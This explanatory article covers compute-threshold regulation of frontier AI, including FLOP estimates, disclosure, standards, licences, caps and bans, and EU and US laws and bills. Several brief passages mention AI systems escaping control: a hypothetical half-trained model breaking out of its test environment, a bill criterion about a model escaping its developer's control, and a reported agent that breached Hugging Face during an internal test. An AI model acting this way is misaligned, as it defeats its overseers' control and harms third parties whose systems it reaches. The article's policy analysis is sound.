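# Regulating Frontier AI Training Compute with Mandatory Standards Instead of Bans

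## Training compute and the kinds of rule short of a ban

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have used it to identify the few models that might cause large-scale harm and to place special duties on the companies that train them. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The duties range from filing a notice to halting work altogether, but most let a developer build and sell its model once it has met the legal requirements.

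### What training compute measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts by repeatedly running data through the model. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. A single multiplication or addition on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs in its training run.

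Chip speed is a different quantity from training compute and is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week and would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is why developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel.

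Inference compute is what a model uses after training, when it answers questions or carries out tasks. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model gives so many answers that their total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Even the research half is mostly not training compute as laws count it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased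 models.

Developers have made their training runs larger because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink fairly smoothly as its training compute, parameters and data grow. Practical abilities tend to improve too, though less predictably and sometimes in jumps. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5× a year, partly because each dollar now buys more computation.

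### Why regulators count operations

Expense is one attraction. Imagine a developer that plans a training run of 3×10^26 FLOP. The run would be very large but not unprecedented, since Epoch AI puts the largest known one, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26. Denain and Wu give a formula for the bill:

Cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

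Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, utilisation of 15% to 35%, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The imagined run would then cost between $360 million and $1.7 billion. At the middle values, it would cost about $760 million and occupy 100,000 chips for about 140 days. An American company would probably pay less, because Denain and Wu chose their utilisation for the H800, which has slower memory and connections than Nvidia's H100. Heim and Koessler's older figure of $70 million per 10^26 operations would bring the cost down to $210 million, but it assumes a rental price they call rather optimistic. At any of these costs, a university group or small start-up will not cross such a threshold by accident, so a rule that starts there spares them the paperwork.

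Operations are also easy to count. A developer can work out the total from the model's design and the quantity of data, or from chip-hours, the unit in which cloud companies already bill. Both methods work in advance, which matters for any rule meant to apply during training. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a company that has reserved 100,000 chips for five months knows roughly how large its run will be.

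The compute supply chain is also concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But it thinks that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading AI developers, so there is hardware that a newcomer with enough money could train on.

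Compute is still only a rough proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. They conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide whose models to examine, and then use closer tests to decide what precautions a model needs.

The first thresholds roughly followed this logic. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The EU's AI Act, adopted on 13 June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for such models.

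### From disclosure to a ban

A threshold determines which developers a rule covers, but their obligations depend on the legal instrument. People who argue about "regulating AI" often have different instruments in mind. The table lists seven in order of increasing force.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | When the duty applies | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give the government or the public specified information | Before or during training, at release, and after serious incidents | The government must show that a report is false or missing |
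| Mandatory standard | Meet set requirements for security, testing and risk reduction | From training through release and use | The government must show a breach |
| Audit | Open its records and models to an outside examiner | At set intervals, or before release | The developer must satisfy the examiner that it complies |
| Licence | Apply for government approval and wait for it | Before training, before release, or both | The developer must show that it meets the criteria |
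| Emergency order | Suspend or restrict a particular model for a limited time | Whenever a grave danger comes to light | The government must show the danger |
| Cap | Keep every training run below a fixed amount of compute | When it plans the run | The government need only show that the run went over |
| Ban | Refrain from the activity altogether | Before any work begins | The government need only show that the activity took place |

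The ranking reflects how far the state can go against a developer that has followed every rule so far. A licence would rank above an emergency order if the measure were the burden in an ordinary year, because every covered model has to wait for a licence and hardly any would ever be subject to an emergency order.

All seven are legal duties. A company can drop a voluntary commitment without breaking a regulatory rule, though a false public claim about safety might still expose it to a suit for misleading advertising. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is voluntary for companies. It invites them to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full release, according to Burg and Worcester (2026) in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. A Hoover Institution paper adds that the order expressly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

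Suppose the imagined developer is about to start its 140-day run. Under a disclosure rule, it files a notice stating how much compute it plans to use and how it protects the model from theft. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, use "disclosure" only for information given to the public and call reports to a regulator "registration", but the developer's position is much the same under both. When the run ends, the developer's testers find that the model can plan a damaging attack on a hospital's computer network. The developer must report the finding but may still release the model the next day.

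A mandatory standard requires the developer to act on a finding of risk. It must reduce the risk to the level the standard sets, by retraining the model, blocking certain requests or restricting access, and can then release the model without asking anyone. If it skips this work, a regulator has to discover the failure and bring a case. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists the usual penalties, from public naming and fines to exclusion from the market in egregious cases, and notes that such enforcement comes after the fact. The strictness of the standard depends a good deal on who writes it. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal of October 2026, as described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write the requirements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026), a bill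 drafted in July, would have each large developer write and publish its own safety framework, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

Audits let an outsider check what a developer tells the regulator. The House bill contains two versions. Large developers would face a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks. For the very largest, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a licensed independent verification organization that judges whether the framework and the precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, with access to unredacted records at any time. A developer with an undemanding framework might pass the first audit easily but could fail the second. Guha and colleagues warn that auditors who are paid by the developer and work to malleable standards may approve its practices without real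 scrutiny. Government licensing of the verifiers only partly addresses this problem, since the developer would still hire them.

A developer under a standard can go ahead without hearing from the government, but one that needs a licence must wait for approval. If the licence covers deployment, the developer can complete the 140-day run but cannot release the model until the agency approves it, much as with a new drug. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, takes this form. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), it would keep an advanced model out of interstate and foreign commerce until the model met safety criteria under a programme run by the Department of Energy.

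If the licence covers development, the training run cannot start until it is granted. At the middle rental price above, 100,000 idle chips cost $5.4 million a day, though a company would give them other work in the meantime. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for accepting such a delay because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. It compares the arrangement to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights. Even so, it reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. Guha and colleagues are more sceptical, and think an agency with the necessary criteria and tests would take months or years to set up.

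An emergency order can reach a developer that has met every standard and holds every licence. Suppose that on day 100 an outside evaluator finds a half-trained version of the model breaking out of its test environment. Under the House bill, a verification organization that judged the risk catastrophic and imminent would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict development or deployment. A draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets a stricter test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or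 the model's escape from its developer's control. The law firm notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has done harm on that scale. That suggests such orders would be rare, but the test concerns future harm, so the developer could face one even if its model had not yet harmed anyone.

A cap limits the size of a training run regardless of the developer's safety work. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP could proceed under a ceiling of 10^27 but would have to cut the run to a third of its planned size under a ceiling of 10^26. The loss might be temporary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms for language models were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held, the smaller run would match the original plan after about 14 months. The article also mentions proposals for a ceiling with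 exceptions, for instance for a multinational safety consortium or for runs with strong evidence of safety. The second exception would in practice make the cap a licensing requirement for very large runs.

A ban forbids the activity itself, so the developer cannot gain permission by presenting evidence or scaling down its plan. If the law prohibits frontier training, the 3×10^26 run does not happen in that country. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for ideas as different as mandatory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The imagined developer would find such a ban harder to interpret than a cap, because superintelligence is not defined by a number of operations. The developer's lawyers would have to work out whether the planned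 model counted as superintelligence before anyone had built it.

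## How compute thresholds decide who is covered

A compute threshold makes it easier for lawyers to tell whether the duties apply. Before training starts, they can add up the operations in the planned run and compare the total with the number in the law.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their case on six properties of training compute. The most important, and in their view perhaps the most disputed, is its loose link to risk. That risk includes misuse, but also failures, which matter more in capable models because people use them more widely and depend on them more.

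Compute is easy to count, and it is a single number, whereas data quality has many dimensions and benchmark tests soon go out of date. Compute is also hard to game. A developer might stay under a limit on test scores by lowering its model's score on one test without losing much real ability. If it instead cuts compute while keeping the same algorithms, it gets a worse and probably less risky model. Better algorithms weaken this relationship over time, but Heim and Koessler count them as ordinary progress, not evasion.

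A developer can estimate a run's compute before training, so it can have strong security in place before there is a valuable model to steal. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the model or its data. Large runs are expensive, which helps keep small companies below the threshold. But the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold covers smaller companies as time passes.

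Heim and Koessler point out, however, that much of the risk lies outside the model. It depends on how many people want to misuse AI, whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and how well institutions cope with accidents, none of which a regulator can learn by counting operations.

They therefore propose matching the duty to the quality of the measure. A crude measure can justify light, provisional duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, but burdensome, lasting restrictions should wait for better evidence. A regulator might demand a few precautions at the threshold, but should let the developer drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment, and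 the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Neither threshold measures actual harm. These examples support using compute as a first filter, but they are a poor argument for using it alone to decide which models a company may build.

### Estimating a training run

For most large language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

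C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how the parameters should change takes about four more operations. For models that send each token through only part of their network, N includes only the active parameters.

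Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a quarter of the 10^26 in the main American texts. The same model would reach the EU threshold after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens and the American one after about 83 trillion. A company could therefore have to meet the EU's full set of duties for a model that no American frontier law with a 10^26 threshold covers.

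The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both this formula and an estimate based on the number of chips, their running time and their achieved speed, the method that gave 140 days on 100,000 chips for the imagined run. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. This matters only near the threshold, where a developer that honestly reports 8×10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04×10^25. A developer that estimates a total below the threshold must keep tracking it during training and after release, because later training can raise it above the threshold.

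### What counts towards the total

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training builds its general abilities from a huge body of data. Fine-tuning trains it further on selected examples, and reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks and adjusts its parameters to favour successful attempts.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws connecting compute with performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning adds little compute, usually about 1% and at most about 14% for the large models that they knew of. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting each time would be a burden. The argument that fine-tuning adds little is weaker now, because developers spend far more compute on reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. Even 14% can push a model over a threshold. A pre-training run of 9×10^24 FLOP is below the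 EU threshold of 10^25, but adding 14% brings it to about 1.03×10^25.

Both the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, and the Commission count compute from the later stages of training. The bill includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot reduce its total by switching number formats.

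Under the European Commission's broader principle, a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The House bill does not mention synthetic data. A developer just under 10^26 could argue that generating the data was not part of "the original training run", and the bill's wording does not clearly settle the question.

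The Commission also lets a developer leave out the compute used for safety testing, for experiments that only informed its researchers, and for training auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer that uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, can also leave out the compute used to train the parent. A company could thus distil a model from a parent far above 10^25 and count only the compute used to train the smaller model and to generate any private data for it with the parent.

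### The thresholds in law

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is the Commission's rough guide to whether a model that generates language, images or video is "general-purpose". A chess program trained with more compute is still outside the Act because it can do only one thing. The consultation draft of the Commission's guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest examples were research models from non-commercial groups.

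Article 51 of the AI Act sets the higher threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, for instance with benchmark results that place its model well behind the most advanced ones. It has to produce the evidence itself, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It also cannot argue that its precautions have made the model safe, because the Commission regards precautions as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

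The Commission may also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It has had this power since 2 August 2025, but no such designation appears to be public. These two procedures bring the EU system close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because the threshold creates a presumption that other evidence can overturn.

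The American laws and bills define a frontier model partly by the compute used to train it. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Several other laws and bills take a similar approach. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as closely related.

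| Regime | What brings a model or company in | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
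| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, with a $500 million revenue test | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Development of frontier models | Enacted in 2026; yearly independent audits begin in 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | A compute figure that the Act leaves to a presidential decree; the government's draft decree put it at 10^26 FLOP | In force since 22 January 2026 |
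| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties in two upper tiers | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026; in the House Energy and Commerce Committee |

The last row could still change. Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The 10^26 formula failed in Utah, where a bill with the same compute and revenue tests as California's died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

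### Revenue and spending tests

A compute threshold alone would require the same paperwork from a university spin-off as from Google. American drafters have addressed this by also testing a company's size. The U.S. House bill has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Gross revenue, previous 36 months | AI development spending, previous 36 months |
|---|---|---|
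| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Under the bill's text, a company's tier depends on its compute and its spending, and it enters an upper tier only if it meets both tests. The figures include affiliates, so a large technology company cannot avoid an upper tier by placing its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Spending covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company's accountants classify it. A company's tier can change on the first day of any month. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the bill differently, as setting obligations according to what a system can do.

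The revenue test for the large tier is easy to meet, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, while California's threshold is $500 million in a single year. The spending test keeps small companies out, but a company that trains a frontier model may find it hard to stay below $1 billion. At the middle rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $250 million. If such final runs make up 10% to 23% of a developer's research computing, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole research programme costs $1.1 billion to $2.5 billion. Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million per run would keep the total under the limit, so an efficient newcomer might still fall outside the tier.

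The two tests together leave a gap. A laboratory that has spent $8 billion of its investors' money but has nothing to sell would have no revenue, so it would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, however powerful its model. The rule on affiliates would cover it if a large company controlled it, but not if its money came from many minority investors. Dropping the revenue test for companies with very high spending would close the gap, but lowering the revenue threshold would not, because this laboratory earns nothing.

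The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At $250 million per 10^26 operations, $100 million buys 4×10^25 operations. At Heim and Koessler's price, it buys 1.4×10^26. Two companies could therefore honestly disagree about whether the same run crosses the training-cost threshold. The amount of compute needed to reach that threshold also rises whenever chips get cheaper.

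### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose the developer finishes its 3×10^26 FLOP training run and decides not to sell the model. Only its own engineers use it, to write software and help design the next model.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train the model, so the law applies even if it keeps the model private. If the company is in the large tier, its safety framework must explain how it decides whether to use the model internally, and according to Rep. Trahan's office, it must also report catastrophic risks from such use. It would not have to publish a report on the model's capabilities, which is due only when a developer supplies a model to others. The company's lawyers might argue that a model used only by staff falls outside the bill's definition of a foundation model as one "made available or used in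 interstate or foreign commerce". This argument looks weak, because the bill's provisions on internal use would then have little to apply to.

The Kill Switch Act is much easier to escape because it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. It also excludes incidents that occur within structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered that breach, although lawyers could argue about whether the agent was still "within" a test once it had broken into another company's systems.

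The EU's AI Act imposes duties on a "provider", meaning someone who develops a model and places it on the market. That last phrase comes from product law and means supplying the model for the first time in the Union, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a strict reading, a developer that never supplies its model to anyone is not a provider and has no duties under the Act, whether the training run used 10^25 FLOP or 10^28.

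The European Commission reads the phrase more broadly. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that maintains the code of a chatbot with European customers might well qualify. A model that only helps researchers design its successor is a harder case, because its work may eventually lead to a product but no customer depends on it yet.

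Other parts of the law support the broad reading because they apply to a developer's work well before release. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and the duty to assess systemic risks covers the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission says begins with the large pre-training run. A sceptic can reply that these rules bind only developers that intend to sell the model in Europe, because no others will become providers.

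The Act may also cover some unreleased models, because the Commission's lifecycle approach treats everything a developer builds from one pre-training run as the same model. If a developer had already released one version in Europe, an unreleased version with more reinforcement learning would seem to carry the same duties, but a model from a new pre-training run would not. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, a developer that keeps a new model strictly for research probably has the stronger argument that the Act does not cover that model.

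### A heavily modified open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train them further. Suppose a start-up downloads the model from the earlier calculation, which took 2.4×10^25 FLOP to train, and improves it with a large training run of its own. The law has to specify whether the start-up is responsible for the resulting model.

The European Commission says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a start-up modifies a model trained with 2.4×10^25 FLOP, a third of which is 8×10^24. If the start-up uses 5×10^24 FLOP, it remains a user of the model. If it uses 9×10^24, it becomes a provider, and because the original model was above 10^25,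 the Commission presumes that the modified one also has high-impact capabilities. The start-up must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, even if it releases its version under an open-source licence.

The start-up may not know how much compute the original developer used. It can see the number of parameters in the files it downloaded, but it also needs the number of training tokens, which the developer may have kept secret. If it cannot reasonably find out or estimate the total, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The start-up's run of 5×10^24 FLOP would then make it a provider. A company modifying a very large model therefore has good reason to press the original developer for the figure.

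When an original model falls just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the one-third rule can leave nobody responsible for the systemic risks of a modified version. If a second company adds 2×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9×10^24, the new model's total is 1.1×10^25, because the Commission's counting rules include the compute behind any parameters a developer starts from. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, too little to become a provider under the guide, and the first company's model was below the threshold. This can happen whenever the original run took between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. That range is narrow, and the Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

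A company can also be covered because of a model it did not train. Suppose an American developer clearly states that its model is not for distribution or use in the EU, and a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it there. The European company becomes the model's provider, even if it has not changed the model, and would have to assess its systemic risks.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill contains no one-third rule. It counts the original run together with whatever fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and does not specify whether the developer must have done the original run itself. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model that was trained with 1.2×10^26 operations, using 10^22 more, less than a ten-thousandth of the original. On a literal reading, the start-up has trained a frontier model because the combined total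 is above 10^26. Its small budget would keep it in the lowest tier, but it would still have to publish a report on the model and report serious safety incidents. A narrower reading, covering only developers that perform most of the training themselves, seems closer to the sponsors' stated aim of focusing on the largest developers.

The bill's definition of "substantial modification" leaves unclear whether the law would cover companies that fine-tune open-weight models. It describes a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, which may involve no training. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the detailed criteria. If those criteria included a minimum share of compute, as the Commission's do, most companies that fine-tune these models would know they were not covered.

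## Where compute is a poor guide to danger, and what could replace it

A compute threshold covers the right models only if models that could do great harm need more training compute than the threshold and most other models need less. Critics say that neither condition holds reliably, and that both are becoming less reliable as the technology improves.

If a harmless model is above the compute threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if a dangerous model is below the threshold, its developer may release it without any legal duty to test it.

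### Harmless models above the threshold

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models as time passes. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took five times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train. Grok 4, the largest known run, took about fifty times the threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning started with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow 4.1× a year. They got this rate by averaging the 6.3× annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 with a separate estimate of 3.4×, which they gave three times the weight. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that share among models of different sizes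 according to past patterns. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the share taken by the single largest run.

Their median forecasts are below. The first three counts are cumulative, and the last includes only models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
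|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are wide: 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, all the actual counts fell within its intervals, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is limited evidence that it forecasts well. Their database also leaves out less notable models, which makes the forecasts too low, but some of the models they count are available only in China and would not be subject to EU or American rules.

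Epoch AI's list of known models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, two of them estimated to be above 10^26. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it cannot confidently place below 10^25 FLOP. The list has no releases after mid-2025, so it cannot test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026, but 33 is about what the forecast implies for mid-2025. Separately, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

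These numbers overstate the growth in regulated companies. The 33 models on the list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI made eight of the models. A company can reuse much of its safety framework from one model to the next, although a regulator still has to look at each model.

A high count is a problem only if the additional models are harmless, and some probably are, at least with respect to weapons and cyberattacks. The list includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, which generate video, and a model from the oil company Aramco that used barely more than 10^25 FLOP. Models like Aramco's are a particular difficulty for the EU because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which are now far ahead. But if the concern is a fixed level of ability, the hundredth model that can help with a cyberattack is about as dangerous as the first.

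### Dangerous models below the threshold

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed falls to a tenth after this many years:

t = log 10 ÷ log r

If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP will need 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years. At 6× a year, the same drop will take about 1.3 years. The nine-month doubling cited earlier is about 2.5× a year, and at that rate the drop will take 2.5 years.

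Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6×10^26 FLOP. A developer could have matched it with less than 10^26 FLOP by October 2026 at the slowest of these rates, or by the end of 2025 at 6× a year. These rates are averages for general performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

Growth in training runs is a reason to raise the threshold, and gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. To keep pace with the largest runs, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise fivefold a year, reaching 2.5×10^27 after two years. To keep covering the same abilities, it would have to fall by two-thirds a year, to about 1.1×10^25 over the same period. Officials who think the threshold is out of date may therefore differ on whether to raise or lower it.

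A model's abilities also depend on inference compute. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, which can make them much better at hard tasks without more training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's threshold, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none ties any duty to inference compute.

Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward, because the amount varies from one use to the next. A developer cannot total it before release, and a regulator that monitored it query by query would intrude on users' privacy. A simpler rule would require developers to test their models with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. But that would help only with models the law already covers, and not with smaller models that become dangerous when run with more inference compute.

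Distilled models cause a similar problem, because the European Commission does not count the parent model's training compute in their totals. Two models with the same official compute total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

Biological models are a harder case because they need so little compute. ESM3, a model trained on protein data, took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so thresholds designed for chatbots cannot separate risky biological models from safe ones, though this does not show that ESM3 is dangerous. To cover such models, Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

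The EU has no such threshold, so it would have to rely on the Commission's power to designate individual models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, partly because of the model's unusual inputs and outputs, which are among the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose. It might also face the stricter interpretation in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), which requires a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to pose a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it.

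### What critics and defenders disagree about

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded from these weaknesses that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that training compute has no stable relationship with risk, and that a model's abilities depend partly on how people use it after training. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes researchers as divided on thresholds. Some defend well-designed compute thresholds, Hooker would avoid them, and others would accept them alongside measures closer to the risk itself.

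*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) takes the last of these positions. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. The report concludes that training compute should not be used alone and may work best as an inexpensive initial filter. Its reasons are that different kinds of model use vastly different amounts of compute, that better algorithms would force frequent updates to the threshold, and that training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. According to the report, inference, synthetic data and training on other models' outputs have made these problems worse.

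Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of Hooker's critique. Heim and Koessler also wanted compute to serve as a first filter, so the critique applies mainly to laws that make it the only test. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include Heim, propose regular reviews and continuing advice from expert groups to deal with ageing thresholds. They also propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. Ansari calls their study the most technically detailed defence of the EU threshold, but notes that it leaves open how to handle inference.

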